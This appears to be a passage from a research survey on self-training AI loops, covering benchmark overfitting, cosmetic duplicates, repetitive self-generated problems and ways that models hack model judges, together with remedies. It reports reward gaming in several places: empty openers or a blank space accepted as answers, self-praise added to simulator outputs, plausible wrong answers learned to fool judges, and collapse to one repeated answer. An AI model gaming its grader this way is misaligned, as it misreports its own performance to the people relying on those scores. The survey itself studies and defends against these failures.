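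Both agents from the fixed run more than doubled the starting score on unseen problems, which means much of what they learned was general. The results also don't show that the run stored answers. Li and colleagues attribute its lower scores to the way selection worked on a fixed test. Once the agents could solve a stable part of the test, selection mostly favoured edits that preserved those solutions or improved them slightly. No new problems rewarded broader skills, so the loop kept changing the code but the agents learned little.

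Changing the tasks didn't reliably prevent a gap either. In generation 9 of the run with changing tasks, the agent with the best development score solved 11.9% of the held-out problems, slightly fewer than the initial agent.

### Separating memorisation from harder tasks

A system that scores much lower on a new benchmark may have memorised the old one, or the new one may just be harder. In *RRSI*, Xia, Han and colleagues (2026) evolved an agent's harness on 120 legal tasks, then tested it on three other benchmarks of office work. A version of their loop with no safeguards against overfitting scored 92.8 on the legal tasks and averaged 40.3 on the others, but this gap alone doesn't show that it memorised the legal tasks.

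Nearly all of this difference of more than 52 points comes from the benchmarks themselves. The original harness had scored 89.4 and 39.7, a gap of almost 50 points, before the loop made any edits. The better measure of what the loop learned is the gain on each benchmark, which was 3.4 points on the legal tasks and 0.6 on the others.

A gain can shrink on different work even without memorisation, since the improvement may matter less there. The cleanest check uses new items that resemble the old ones as closely as possible. In 2024, Hugh Zhang and colleagues at Scale AI did this for GSM8K, a popular test of grade-school mathematics, by having people write more than 1,000 new problems that matched the originals in style and difficulty. Because the new problems, called GSM1k, were meant to be no harder, a lower score on them suggested memorisation. Some models scored several points lower, while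 the strongest models of the time showed little or no drop.

Xia and colleagues had something close to such a twin in a set of 40 further tasks, drawn from the same legal benchmark but never used by the loop. They also tested four earlier methods from the same starting harness. The table gives the gain in points for each.

| Method | 120 tasks used for evolution | 40 unseen tasks from the same benchmark | Average of three other benchmarks |
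|---|---|---|---|
| Plain loop | +3.4 | +2.0 | +0.6 |
| Meta-Harness | +3.6 | +2.3 | +0.9 |
| HarnessX | +2.4 | +2.2 | 0.0 |
| TTHE | +1.7 | +1.6 | −1.7 |
| Agentic Harness Engineering | +1.3 | +1.8 | −0.5 |
| RRSI | +1.1 | +2.3 | +3.9 |

The four earlier methods gained an average of about 2.3 points on the tasks they evolved on and 2.0 on unseen tasks from the same benchmark, but lost 0.3 on other benchmarks. If the loops had mainly memorised individual tasks, most of the gain would have disappeared on the unseen tasks. They seem to have learned patterns that hold across this benchmark but not beyond it, perhaps its document formats or the preferences of the model judge that marks it. Testing on fresh items from the same source would not reveal that kind of fitting.

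RRSI limits how many changes an edit can combine and rejects edits that mention task names or answers, among other restrictions. It had the smallest gain on the evolution tasks and the largest on the other benchmarks. The differences are small and one test set has only 40 tasks, so the methods' ranking matters less than the overall pattern.

Room for improvement also affects how much of a gain carries over. In a separate coding experiment, RRSI raised Claude Opus 4.8 by 6.0 points on the benchmark it evolved on, from 74.2 to 80.2, but by only 1.8 on SWE-bench Verified, where the model already scored 82.0. As a share of the remaining failures, the gains were about 23% and 10%, so the higher starting score explains only part of the shortfall.

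The Mendel Gödel Machine gained 42.4 points on the evolution tasks but only 10.0 and 13.3 elsewhere. Differences between the tasks, rather than memorisation, appear to explain most of this gap. Liu and colleagues ran the final agent on the full Polyglot benchmark, where it solved 210 of 225 tasks. The 225 include the 60 evolution tasks, so the agent must have solved at least 150 of the other 165. Unless those were much easier to begin with, memorising the 60 tasks cannot account for the gain.

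Liu and colleagues report that one lesson the agent learned was to treat tests as strict contracts and match function names, expected values and error messages exactly. This helps explain the result, because exact matching is useful throughout a set of short exercises but less useful on SWE-bench Pro, where an agent must first find the right files in a large codebase.

*SelfImprove-Bench* (Xu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested existing self-improvement methods at several levels of generalisation and found that their gains were inconsistent across levels. In *The Trinity* (2026), by contrast, a system that improved itself on 28 benchmarks at once raised its average on them from 39.1 to 73.2, and its average on 16 unseen benchmarks from 42.1 to 64.1, a gain about two-thirds as large. Training on so many benchmarks may well have helped the improvement carry over, because a trick that works on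 only one of them barely changes an average of 28. The two averages cover different tasks, though, so the smaller gain on the unseen benchmarks could reflect memorisation, a different mix of skills or both.

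## Cosmetic variation: new surface, same solution

Many changes in a self-training loop are cosmetic variation, meaning they alter only appearance, such as variable names, the order of steps or the wording of a question, whereas a memorised answer changes what a system does on some test items. Cosmetic variation can't improve a system, but a loop can wrongly count it as progress when the loop or its grader responds to surface features.

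### When two solutions are the same

Two solutions differ only cosmetically if they behave alike on every input the claim covers, not just on the test items. For the date function, those inputs include anything a customer might type into the booking form. If a new version renames a variable and checks for slashes before hyphens, but returns the same date for every such string, it is the same solution. A version with a lookup table for three strings is a different solution, because it returns different dates for those three.

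No algorithm can determine for every pair of programs whether they behave identically, but testing them on a sample of inputs gives a usable estimate. A single disagreement proves that they differ. If they agree on n randomly drawn inputs, then with 95% confidence they disagree on at most about 3/n of all inputs. That limit is 7.5% after agreement on 40 inputs and 0.3% after agreement on 1,000. The test needs no answer key because it only compares the programs' outputs with each other.

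Whether a change is cosmetic sometimes depends on what counts as behaviour. A rewrite that only makes a program faster is cosmetic if the claim is about correctness, but not if the claim is about speed. Speed can also change the output, because under AlphaEvolve's time limits a faster search program can try more constructions and may return a better one.

A new constant that changes the output on a single instance is not cosmetic, but it may still be worthless. For example, the rule that assigned dates before May to next year changed some visible answers without making the function better at reading dates.

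A new random seed changes the result of one run but not the range of results over many runs. Programs that use randomness should be compared by those ranges, so a new seed is cosmetic even if it produces a record score. Rewording a prompt is different because language models react to wording, but a rewrite can change some results without being a true improvement, as in Hu and Tang's loops.

### How duplicates pay in program search

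If a program's score can vary between runs, each renamed copy is another chance at a lucky score. The winner's curse therefore applies even when every candidate is a copy of the same program. When the evaluator is deterministic, copies tie with the original and the keep-if-better rule rejects them. A rule that accepts ties would promote them and fill the log with changes that had no effect.

Copies can also dominate the pool from which a search picks its parents. *CODEEVOLVE* (Assumpção, Ferreira and colleagues, 2025) describes an open-source relative of AlphaEvolve that adds every program that runs successfully to its population. When it refines strong programs, it picks a parent with probability inversely proportional to the program's rank. In a population of 20, the top program would be picked 28% of the time. If four copies of it held ranks two to five, the same solution would be picked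 63% of the time.

Even rules that encourage exploration can favour copies. *ShinkaEvolve* (Lange, Imajuku and Cetin, 2025) describes several parent-selection rules, one of which multiplies a program's performance weight by 1/(1 + number of children) so that the search returns to programs with few children. A strong program with nine children has a tenth of its original weight, but a renamed copy starts with no children and gets the full weight. CodeEvolve keeps the best program in each region of a map, and the recommended map sorts programs by fitness and running time. A copy that differs only in running more slowly could therefore get its own place in the map.

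The number of cosmetic candidates is hard to estimate. Assumpção and colleagues counted improvements on three mathematical problems, with three runs of each. Among evaluated programs, 15.5% to 27.7% of those from edits meant to refine strong programs strictly improved on a parent, compared with 3.8% to 19.3% of those from more exploratory edits. The rest included programs that crashed or scored worse, so most may have been real changes that failed.

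The reported figures imply that another 39% to 58% of the refining edits ran successfully but didn't beat the parent. That share is only a rough upper limit on cosmetic edits, because a search program that uses randomness can beat its parent by luck even when the edit is cosmetic.

A large edit doesn't necessarily change the underlying strategy either. Between 86% and 94% of edits spanned more than 80% of the parent program, but as Assumpção and colleagues point out, someone still has to judge whether such a rewrite changes the approach.

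### What novelty filters catch and miss

A novelty filter tries to reject duplicates before the loop evaluates them. In ShinkaEvolve, a model turns the editable part of each new program into an embedding, a list of numbers that places similar code close together. The filter compares this embedding with those of the programs in the same subpopulation. If the highest similarity is above a threshold such as 0.95, a language model reads the code to check whether the new program is meaningfully different. Lange and colleagues found that rejecting similar programs clearly helped on a circle-packing problem, while adding the language model check helped only slightly.

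The filter compares text rather than behaviour, so it can accept a duplicate or reject a new program. If a model rewrites a loop as a function that calls itself, the same algorithm may look new enough to pass. Changing "less than" to "less than or equal to" can alter a program's results while leaving its text almost identical, and the program then survives only if the language model's second check recognises it as new. A filter that checks only the current population may also readmit a program that the search discarded earlier.

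Sakarvadia, Ciccone and Raffel (2026), in *Initialization Improves LLM-Driven Discovery*, tested such filters more widely, using 12 simple search systems on five tasks, including job scheduling, circle packing and writing a prompt for grade-school mathematics. The filters removed exact duplicates or applied similarity thresholds of 0.8 and 0.95, with and without a model's judgment.

On average, the filters made candidates more varied on four of the five tasks, but they did not reliably raise the best score. In circle packing, the average best score was 2.44 without a filter and between 2.04 and 2.34 with one. The margins of error were wide, so this is only weak evidence that the filters lower scores. It still suggests that the gain in ShinkaEvolve's own test may not carry over to other systems.

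Part of the difficulty is choosing a similarity threshold, because typical similarity varies by task. On the job-scheduling task, the average similarity between unfiltered candidates was 0.98, so a threshold of 0.95 would flag a typical new candidate. The average for the mathematics prompts was only 0.60, so the same threshold would flag far fewer of them.

Growing similarity is also not always a fault. Sakarvadia and colleagues found that candidates tended to become more alike as a search went on, even in some of the most successful runs. A search that has found a good approach may do best by refining it, and a useful small refinement can look like a copy. Light filtering worked better when the researchers built a starting population from the best of many independent attempts, where a threshold of 0.98 removed near-exact copies without losing much quality.

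Comparing programs' outputs on a shared set of inputs, or using tools to strip out cosmetic edits before comparing the programs, would address the problem more directly. But running every candidate on extra inputs takes up time that a novelty filter is meant to save.

### Practice problems in new wording

When a self-training loop generates its own practice problems, cosmetic variation can make a narrow curriculum look broad. For example, one problem is to find how many rabbits are in a group of chickens and rabbits, given the total number of heads and legs. Another is to find how many motorcycles are in a car park of cars and motorcycles, given the total number of vehicles and wheels. The problems share few words, but the same pair of equations solves both.

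R-Zero, a system from 2025, trains two copies of a model against each other. The challenger writes mathematics questions, and the solver attempts each one several times. The challenger receives the most reward when the solver's most common answer makes up half of its attempts, which suggests that the question is neither too easy nor too hard. It loses reward when a question's wording overlaps with that of others in the same batch. The solver then trains on its own majority answers.

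In *R-Diverse*, Li, He and colleagues (2026) found that R-Zero's penalty for repeated wording fell during training while repetition of the underlying problems rose. The challenger could avoid the penalty by rewording a problem or reusing one from an earlier batch.

GPT-4o judged whether each new question duplicated any of the three most similar earlier ones. The share it marked as duplicates rose from 71% to 84%. These levels are probably too high, because GPT-4o was instructed to count two questions as duplicates if they used the same core technique, and to lean towards "duplicate" when in doubt. The rise is more informative than the levels. A growing stock of earlier questions makes matches more likely, but that alone doesn't explain the rise, because the share fell from 59% to 53% under R-Diverse, whose stock was also growing.

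The repetition coincided with a loss of ability. With a 4-billion-parameter model, R-Zero's average on seven mathematics benchmarks peaked at 49.1% in the third round and fell to 42.9% by the fifth, close to its starting score of 42.6%. An 8-billion-parameter model declined less and finished at 53.1%, above its starting score of 49.2%. Repetition may not be the only cause, since the solver also trains on its own majority answers, some of which are wrong.

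R-Diverse compares questions by the steps needed to solve them. A coding model turns each question into a short Python function with generic variable names and the question's numbers as inputs, which removes story details such as chickens or cars. The loop then penalises questions whose functions resemble those from the current batch or earlier rounds. With this method, the smaller model improved in every round and reached 52.6% after the fifth.

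The final average was 50.5% when Li and colleagues removed the comparison of solution code, and 49.6% when they removed the memory of earlier rounds. Such gaps could be partly noise. R-Diverse's score on one of the seven benchmarks, the 2025 AIME contest, rose from 2.2% to 16.0% between the second and fourth rounds, which alone moves the average by two points. The method also depends on writing a question as code, so it suits mathematics better than subjects like history.

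The paper's examples from R-Zero show that it is hard to judge a curriculum by its appearance. R-Zero's number-theory questions grow more elaborate over five rounds, but the answer to each is the smallest number that meets some list of conditions. A program could try to solve all of them by testing one number after another, even though a person would need different ideas for each.

The first of these questions asks for the smallest whole number n whose square has twice as many divisors as n. No such number exists, because a square always has an odd number of divisors and twice a whole number is even. A solver that relies on majority votes can still settle on an answer and train on it.

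In *Guided Self-Evolving LLMs with Minimal Human Supervision*, Yu, Liang and colleagues (2025) attribute this kind of narrowing to the model's fixed underlying knowledge, which tends to make the problems it writes for itself drift towards familiar material. To counter this, they show the challenger up to five human-written problems as examples and add human-written problems to the solver's training.

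Using 5% of a collection of 232,000 such problems raised the larger model's average on nine benchmarks to 56.7%, compared with 53.7% for R-Zero. Some of this gain may come from training on good problems rather than from less repetition.

Absolute Zero runs code to check its answers, so it avoids training on wrong majority votes. But this check doesn't ensure that the tasks are new. According to Yu and colleagues' summary of its reward, the proposer gets a higher reward when the solver succeeds less often, as long as the solver sometimes succeeds, and no penalty for repeating a task. Repeating a task brings less reward once the solver has mastered it, but a proposer can get around this by making the same kind of task longer or using larger numbers.

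### Surface features that win over model judges

A model judge's input includes a solution's wording as well as its substance, so rewording can raise the score without changing the solution. This problem is separate from that of wrong answers that get high scores because of their content.

Length is a familiar example. In *Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2024), Weizhe Yuan and colleagues had a model write answers, grade them and train on its own preferences. Over three versions, its win rate against GPT-4 Turbo rose from about 10% to about 20%, while its average answer more than doubled in length. A model judge known to favor longer answers decided the wins, so some of the gain probably came from length.

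Researchers soon began to correct for judges' preference for longer answers. AlpacaEval, the benchmark that Yuan and colleagues used, gained a version that estimates what the win rate would be if both answers were equally long. In a 2024 follow-up to the self-rewarding work, Tianhao Wu and colleagues trained on the shortest of the answers that scored close to the top. These corrections address only length, and a judge may have other preferences.

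A judge can be fooled even when it is given a correct answer and only has to decide whether the model's answer matches it. *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a training run in which the model's responses shrank to fewer than 30 tokens, and many were just openers such as "Solution" or "Thought process:". The judge, Qwen2.5-72B, kept marking them correct even though they contained no answer. A correction for long answers would not have helped, because the model gained by writing less.

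Zhao and colleagues then gave ten empty responses to a range of judges on five sets of questions. Some were openers like these, and others were a colon, a full stop or a blank space. On average, Llama 3 70B accepted 80.6% of them, Qwen2.5-72B 66.8%, GPT-4o 14.6%, Claude 4 Sonnet 12.4% and o1 6.0%. Despite its low average, Claude 4 Sonnet accepted a single blank space as the answer to 57.7% of the problems in one mathematics set. These models date from 2024 or 2025, so the rates may not apply to newer judges, but a loop can exploit its own judge with only one phrase that works.

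Asking the judge to reason step by step and taking a majority of five verdicts was unreliable. It lowered the larger Qwen judge's overall error rate from 66.8% to 50.9% but raised a smaller judge's from 12.6% to 40.4%. Hiding the question, so that the judge saw only the response and the correct answer, worked much better in mathematics, where it cut the larger judge's error rate on grade-school problems from 87.6% to zero. On a set of general reasoning questions, the rate fell only from 62.3% to 50.1%, and judges often need the question to assess such answers.

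Training a judge for the task worked best. A small Qwen model trained on 160,000 graded answers accepted 1.1% of the empty responses on average, and 11.5% for the worst phrase. Zhao and colleagues then added 20,000 training examples, each a response cut down to its opening sentence and labelled wrong. This reduced the average to 0.1% and the worst rate to 2.9%, with no real loss of agreement with human graders. Most of the protection therefore came from ordinary training as a grader. The test covered only ten short responses, so longer filler might still get through.

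A response can also contain a real attempt at the task along with praise for itself. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (Qwen Team, 2026) describes this in a model that simulates environments for AI agents. When an agent types a command, for example, the model predicts what the terminal would display. During training, a model judge scored each prediction for format, factual accuracy, consistency, realism and quality. The simulator learned to add phrases such as "operation completed successfully with all fields correctly populated" to its predictions, and to repeat key terms from the judge's instructions. These additions raised its scores without making the simulation more accurate.

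The team applied three remedies:

- For some of the training data, a program checks the prediction and marks it right or wrong. The team combined the judge's scores and these checks in a ratio of 9 to 1.
- The judge's instructions separate content that has only one correct form from content that can vary. The judge marks the first kind by exact match, so praise inserted there earns nothing.
- Strict tags mark where the prediction begins and ends, and the judge sees only that part. Praise in the model's private reasoning can no longer affect the score.

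The Qwen Team say that training with their combined reward was stable, but they do not report how much each remedy reduced self-praise. The tags cannot remove praise that the model places inside the prediction, and exact matching doesn't apply to content that can vary. For that content, the main protection is the program's checks, which cover only part of the data.

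## How loops learn to convince a model judge

Removing filler and self-praise doesn't make a model judge safe to train against, because the content of a wrong answer can also persuade the judge. *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (Wang, 2026) gives an example from grade-school mathematics. Randy drew 5 pictures, Peter drew 3 more than Randy, and Quincy drew 20 more than Peter. A model correctly worked out that they drew 5, 8 and 28 pictures, then gave the total as 31 instead of 41. The judge saw the problem and the solution but not the correct answer, and it accepted the solution.

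The judge had to do the last sum itself to catch this mistake. Without an answer key, it could instead go by whether the answer looked plausible, with sensible steps leading to a clear result. Plausible answers are often correct, but some wrong answers look plausible too.

Training on the judge's verdicts makes wrong answers that the judge accepts more common. Suppose a model attempts a problem four times and gets it wrong each time, but the judge accepts one of the attempts. The loop then trains the model to prefer that attempt to the others. This teaches the model a little about which mistakes the judge accepts and nothing about the correct answer. Over many problems, the model comes to make plausible mistakes instead of obvious ones.

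### The gap between pass rate and accuracy

A short calculation shows how far a judge's pass rate can drift from the truth. Let a be the model's accuracy. Let f be the judge's false-positive rate, the share of wrong answers it accepts, and m its false-negative rate, the share of correct answers it rejects. The judge passes correct answers making up a(1 − m) of the total and wrong answers making up (1 − a)f. Adding these and subtracting the accuracy gives

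pass rate − accuracy = (1 − a) × f − a × m

The gap reaches its maximum of 1 − a when the judge accepts everything, so that f is 1 and m is 0. A model that solves 20% of its problems can therefore score up to 80 percentage points above its true accuracy, while one that solves 90% can score at most 10 points above.

Zhou predicts this ceiling from the accuracy before training, which works only if training doesn't lower accuracy. In one of Wang's experiments, a small model trained against a weak judge fell from 33% accuracy to 2%, while the judge came to accept practically all of its answers. The gap reached about 98 points, although the starting accuracy implied a ceiling of 67.

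### Training on the judge's verdicts

In Zhou's main experiment, the language model Qwen3-4B was both solver and judge. In each of two rounds, it answered 128 grade-school problems four times each, then scored its own answers from 0 to 1 without seeing the answer key. The loop paired answers that scored at least 0.5 with lower-scoring answers to the same problem and trained the model to prefer the higher-scoring ones.

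The audit afterwards used the hidden answer key on 1,319 separate test problems.

Zhou chose the restricted answer format, which suppressed step-by-step reasoning, to keep accuracy low and leave plenty of room for error. The pass rate rose from 72% to 94% while accuracy stayed near 20%. The final gap between them averaged 73.5 points over three runs, close to the ceiling of 79.

Most of that gap was there before training. The untrained model's judge accepted 65.1% of wrong answers and rejected 3.6% of correct ones, which by the formula gives a gap of about 51 points, and training added the other 23.

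Because the solver and the judge were the same model, training might have made the judge more lenient. To rule this out, Zhou had the original, untrained judge grade the trained model's answers to 128 of the test problems. It accepted 89% of the wrong answers, up from 65%, so the wrong answers had become more convincing. The ones it accepted were also shorter on average than before, which means padding wasn't the cause.

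A control run used the same data and training method but rewarded exact matches with the answer key. The gap changed by less than 1 point and accuracy rose by about 3 points. The inflation therefore came from rewarding the judge's verdicts.

The gap was far smaller when the model was more accurate. With step-by-step reasoning, the model solved 76% to 88% of grade-school problems, and the gap was 9 to 13 points. On TruthfulQA, a test of factual questions that invite common misconceptions, accuracy was about 89%, and the judge slightly understated it.

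But low accuracy also occurs naturally, since any model has it on sufficiently hard tasks. Zhou also let a 1.7-billion-parameter model reason freely about recent programming problems. It solved about 30% of them, and even without training, its own verdicts overstated its accuracy by 27.5 percentage points.

Selection alone widened the gap to 59 points when the judge chose one of 16 programs for each problem. Only 29% of the chosen programs passed hidden tests, compared with 27% for a single attempt.

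Wang's experiments come closer to ordinary training. The solvers wrote out their working, and the judges were separate models that stayed fixed. Wang tried 12 combinations of solver and judge and recorded acceptance for 11 of them. Acceptance rose in all 11, but average accuracy on unseen problems never rose by more than 4 points in any of the 12.

The same training raised the larger solver's accuracy (1.5 billion parameters) by 5.4 points when it rewarded correct answers, so that solver could have learned more from a better reward. The smaller solver (0.5 billion parameters) made no detectable gain even with that reward, so its flat accuracy is weaker evidence against the judges.

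Better judges were harder to fool. Late in training, Qwen judges with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters accepted 99%, 86% and 47% of the smaller solver's wrong answers, respectively. But size alone did not make a judge hard to fool, since a Llama judge with 8 billion parameters accepted 76% and an OLMo judge with 7 billion accepted 89%.

Not every loop that trains on its own verdicts goes wrong. When Zhou repeated the self-judging experiment with Gemma-3-12B, the pass rate rose by 16 to 21 points in three of five runs and did not rise in the other two.

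Asking a judge to reason before it gives a verdict may not stop a model from learning to exploit it. In an experiment on open-ended tasks in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026), the scores a small reasoning judge gave the model rose quickly during training, but scores from a much larger judge showed only limited improvement. In another experiment, where a judge compared pairs of responses, the model learned to restate the user's request with extra requirements that its own response met, which could make the competing response look incomplete.

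### Why a panel of judges accepts the same mistakes

To test whether using judges from several developers would solve the problem, Zhou had other judges grade the wrong answers from the main experiment. Only Qwen3-4B's verdicts had shaped the training.

| Judge | Wrong answers accepted before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, used in training | 65% | 91% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 48% | 57% |
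| Gemma-3-12B | 76% | 92% |
| Qwen3-14B | 57% | 77% |
| Panel of Qwen3-4B, Llama and Gemma, all of which must accept | 44% | 55% |

These figures come from the run with the mildest inflation. Averaged over the three runs, the panel accepted 65% of wrong answers after training.

If the three judges had made their errors independently, the panel's acceptance rate for wrong answers would have been the product of their individual rates, which was 24% before training. The actual rate was 44%, so the judges tended to accept the same wrong answers. After training, each judge accepted so many wrong answers on its own that independent errors would have given a panel rate of 47%, not far below the actual 55%.

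When the loop rewarded only answers that all three judges accepted, the share of wrong answers the panel accepted rose from 41% to 73%, and accuracy didn't change. The share accepted by a larger Qwen judge that had no part in the reward also rose, from 56% to 85%.

Wang found that mistakes carried over less readily between judges. Wrong answers that had fooled the smallest Qwen judge hardly fooled a Llama judge, but those that had fooled the larger Qwen judges partly carried over to it. A second judge may therefore help against a weak judge's quirks, but less against mistakes that fool a strong judge.

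The judges on a panel can also reject the same correct answers. Yue and Vance (2026), in *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, trained models to answer factual questions or say "I don't know". An accepted answer scored 1 point, a rejected answer 0 and "I don't know" half a point. When a lenient judge rewarded a wrong answer, the model mostly memorised it for that one question, and only 9% of the effect carried over to new questions. Learning to be convincing in general may be harder when the whole response is a single fact.

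One strict judge rejected 11 of 12 correct training answers about the capitals of former states, such as Yugoslavia. The trained model then answered "I don't know" for 98% of the former-state capitals it could name before training, including ones that never appeared in the training data. When Yue and Vance blocked the words "I don't know", the model got 94% of the refused capitals right, so training had not erased the answers. Training with a majority vote of five judges still made the models stop giving 85% to 95% of these answers, because the judges shared a tendency to reject them.

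### Making the judge answer first

Zhou also told the judge to solve each problem itself before grading and to reject the answer if unsure, but it still accepted 71.9% of wrong answers. Zhou then required the judge to write "My answer:" followed by its own result before comparing that result with the solver's. The share of wrong answers it accepted fell to 1.2%, even though it could see the solver's work in both cases.

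Under the second rule, an answer passes only if it matches the judge's own written answer. A persuasive solution helps only if it changes that answer. If the judge works independently, it can accept a wrong answer only by making the same mistake, so its false-positive rate can't exceed its own error rate. Zhou's judge solved 93% of the problems, which puts the limit at 7%. When the judge was only instructed to work independently, its false-positive rate was 71.9%, which shows that it didn't.

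The 1.2% comes from only 128 problems and is about one accepted mistake. A stricter version, in which the judge never saw the solver's work, gives firmer evidence. On all 1,319 test problems, the judge accepted 1.2% of wrong answers before training and 1.0% after, and still passed 97% of correct ones. When Zhou used these verdicts as the training reward, the judge accepted none of about 380 wrong answers across three runs. This prevented false progress, but accuracy stayed about the same.

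This remedy requires a judge that can solve the task and makes different errors from the solver. In the main experiment, the judge had a large advantage, since the same model solved about 20% of problems in the restricted format but 93% when it worked them out as a judge. A loop that already uses its model's full ability does not have this advantage.

The programming problems are a more realistic test. Having the judge solve each problem first reduced the gap from 38 to 23 points for an 8-billion-parameter judge, but raised it from 59 to 64 for a 1.7-billion-parameter judge, whose own solutions were mostly wrong.

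Some of the benefit may come from extra computation. In the Gemma experiment, a judge that solved the problem itself could write up to 2,048 tokens, compared with 256 for the ordinary judge.

The remedy also requires answers that a program can compare exactly. For open-ended tasks, Zhou suggests that a judge could instead commit to marking criteria or executable tests in advance, but leaves this for future work.

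### Agreement with oneself as a reward

A loop can do without a judge by treating the model's most common answer as correct, as R-Zero's solver does. Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, studied this kind of reward on mathematics problems. A 7-billion-parameter model wrote 32 solutions to each problem, and the loop rewarded those whose final answer matched the most common one.

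At first this worked well. On two of three training sets, the model's best scores on separate contests roughly matched those of a model trained with correct answers. On the third, a harder set of 17,398 problems, the model's scores improved for 400 to 600 steps and then fell sharply, just as the reward jumped. The model had begun to produce nearly random text followed by the same final answer to every problem, which earned the full reward because its solutions all agreed.

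The early gains and the later collapse come from the same process. He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, show that in an idealised update, rewarding the majority multiplies its odds by a constant k. If the majority answer has probability p, then

new p = k × p / (k × p + 1 − p)

Suppose k is 2 and a model gives one wrong answer 60% of the time and the right answer 40% of the time. The wrong answer's share rises to 75%, then 86%, then 92%. A right answer that started at 60% would rise in the same way. For problems with two possible answers, *Co-RL* (2026) proves that this reward pushes accuracy up if it starts above one half and down if it starts below.

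He and colleagues saw the same pattern when they trained a model on 25 problems, one at a time, with a related reward for confidence. The model's preferred answer changed between right and wrong on only three of them. On the other 22, it just became surer of the answer it already preferred.

Training a model on self-agreement can raise its average accuracy because a majority vote over its answers is usually right more often than a single attempt, and training makes single attempts more like the vote. Once the two match, further training of this kind adds little accuracy.

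This doesn't explain why a model would give the same answer to unrelated problems. *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement* (2026) attributes the repeated answer to the weights the problems share. Unlike a change that affects only one problem, a change that pushes every response towards a preferred value earns reward on all the problems at once.

Careful tuning seems to delay the decline rather than prevent it. He et al. varied four training settings across five kinds of self-reward. Nearly every combination eventually got worse, and even the most stable one collapsed after about 1,000 steps.

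Shafayat and colleagues found three ways to keep the early gains, including holding back 1% of the problems, with their correct answers, and stopping training when accuracy on them peaks. Training only on the easiest third of the problems also helped by delaying the decline.

The third is to collect the majority answers once, from the model before training, and never update them. The model then can't earn reward by changing the majority answer. This was much more stable than updating the answers and worked about as well. Yue and Vance had similar success on factual questions by rewarding the untrained model's majority answer, or "I don't know" where its samples disagreed. On average, this came within 0.2 points (out of 100) of training with the answer key. Fixed answers limit how far the loop can drift, but they still contain the original model's errors and add no new knowledge.

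A loop can also reward variety. Hwang and Hwang (2026), in *When Does Exploration Prevent Collapse?*, analyse a bonus for rare answers and work out how large it must be. Suppose that in a group of G answers, G − 1 are the same and one differs. The majority reward gives each of the matching answers 1 point and the odd one 0. The bonus is c × (−log of the answer's share of the group), and it favours the odd answer by c × log(G − 1). The odd answer comes out ahead only if

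c > 1 / log(G − 1)

With groups of eight, c must exceed about 0.51. Many training methods divide each group's rewards by their spread, and a bonus added after this division must be two to three times as large as one added before it.

Hwang and Hwang find three regimes for exploration terms more generally. If the term is too weak, the model always settles on one answer to a problem, and if it is strong enough, the answers always stay varied. At intermediate strengths, the outcome depends on how concentrated the answers were at the start, so preventing collapse early is easier than undoing it later.

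The bonus was tested on 128 mathematics problems, chosen so that the model's initial majority answer was wrong on half of them. Without the bonus, the model settled on a single answer for 66% to 79% of the problems where its answers had initially varied. With the bonus at c = 0.6, this happened on at most 2%. The correct answer also appeared at least once in 32 attempts on 71% of problems, compared with 56% without the bonus.

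But single attempts were right only 36.5% of the time with the bonus, compared with 48.1% without it and 35.4% before training. Here, settling on one answer per problem made single attempts more accurate, even though correct answers disappeared from the alternatives.

The bonus is useful only if something else can pick out the correct answer. In the theory, a bonus that treats all answers alike can't change their ranking, so if the majority answer is wrong, it stays ahead. When a separate scoring model chose among 32 solutions, accuracy was 56.9% with the bonus and 52.6% without it, but the untrained model reached 60.3%.

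### Known answers on a few prompts

A training loop may need such a signal on only a small share of problems. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*, Rentschler and Roberts (2026) had a model solve grade-school math problems and then asked the same model, "Is the answer correct?" The reward was the logarithm of the probability the model gave to "Yes".

Accuracy rose from about 30% to over 90%, almost matching that of a model trained with the answer key. In contrast to Zhou's result, this shows that training on a judge's verdicts can produce large, real gains when the solver can reason and has plenty to learn.

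When Rentschler and Roberts kept training long after accuracy had levelled off, accuracy dropped sharply while the reward continued to rise. The model had filled its solutions with stock assurances that the answer was correct. Averaging the verdicts of four different models made the reward smoother, but accuracy still collapsed.

They then gave the judge the correct answers to a fraction of the training problems in its prompt. Accuracy stayed stable when the judge had answers to 10% of the problems, and declined only slightly when it had answers to 1%.

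It is surprising that known answers for 1% of problems are enough, since a trick that fools the judge still works on the other 99%. Rentschler and Roberts suggest that the known answers anchor the judge's standard of correctness. The logarithmic reward may also help, because it penalizes very low probabilities heavily. Raising the probability of "Yes" from 50% to 99% adds about 0.7 to the reward, but an exposed mistake with a probability of 0.1% scores −6.9. The solver also can't distinguish problems with known answers from the rest, so it can't limit its tricks to the rest.

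The result comes from short arithmetic problems that the model could learn to solve. On a task where it can't find the correct answers, exposing a few mistakes may improve its other answers less.

### When a self-trained judge must stop

Known answers can also determine when a loop stops, without contributing to its reward. *RECURSE* (Liu, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) applies this to a model that trains itself to be a better judge. For each of several criteria, the judge explains whether a response meets it and answers YES or NO. A copy of the model checks the explanation and supplies the reward. The copy receives the judge's new weights after every training step.

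In Liu and colleagues' first design, the checker answered YES or NO, as the judge did. Training made the model more likely to write YES in both roles, so its reward rose from 0.47 to 0.70 while the judge's accuracy stayed at 73%. When they had the checker give a score from 0 to 4 instead, the reward rose by a similar amount, but the judge's accuracy also improved, from 72% to 79%.

Even with this fix, the checker's scores eventually became less reliable. Liu and colleagues therefore monitor both roles on 100 prompts with human-verified answers. If A is the judge's accuracy and e is the checker's average error, scaled from 0 to 1, they calculate

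V = (A + 2 × (1 − e)) / 3

They keep the version with the highest V. Training depends on the difference between two of the checker's scores, so an error in either score can distort that difference.

For a 9-billion-parameter model, V peaked near step 130 of 200. Accuracy on the 100 prompts kept rising, from 73.7% at the chosen version to 75.9% at the end, so a rule based on accuracy alone would have continued training. Meanwhile, accuracy fell from 95.3% to 89.7% on a fuller set of criteria and from 85.9% to 82.9% on a separate medical benchmark. On summaries, the correlation with human ratings fell from 0.44 to 0.35, below its starting value.

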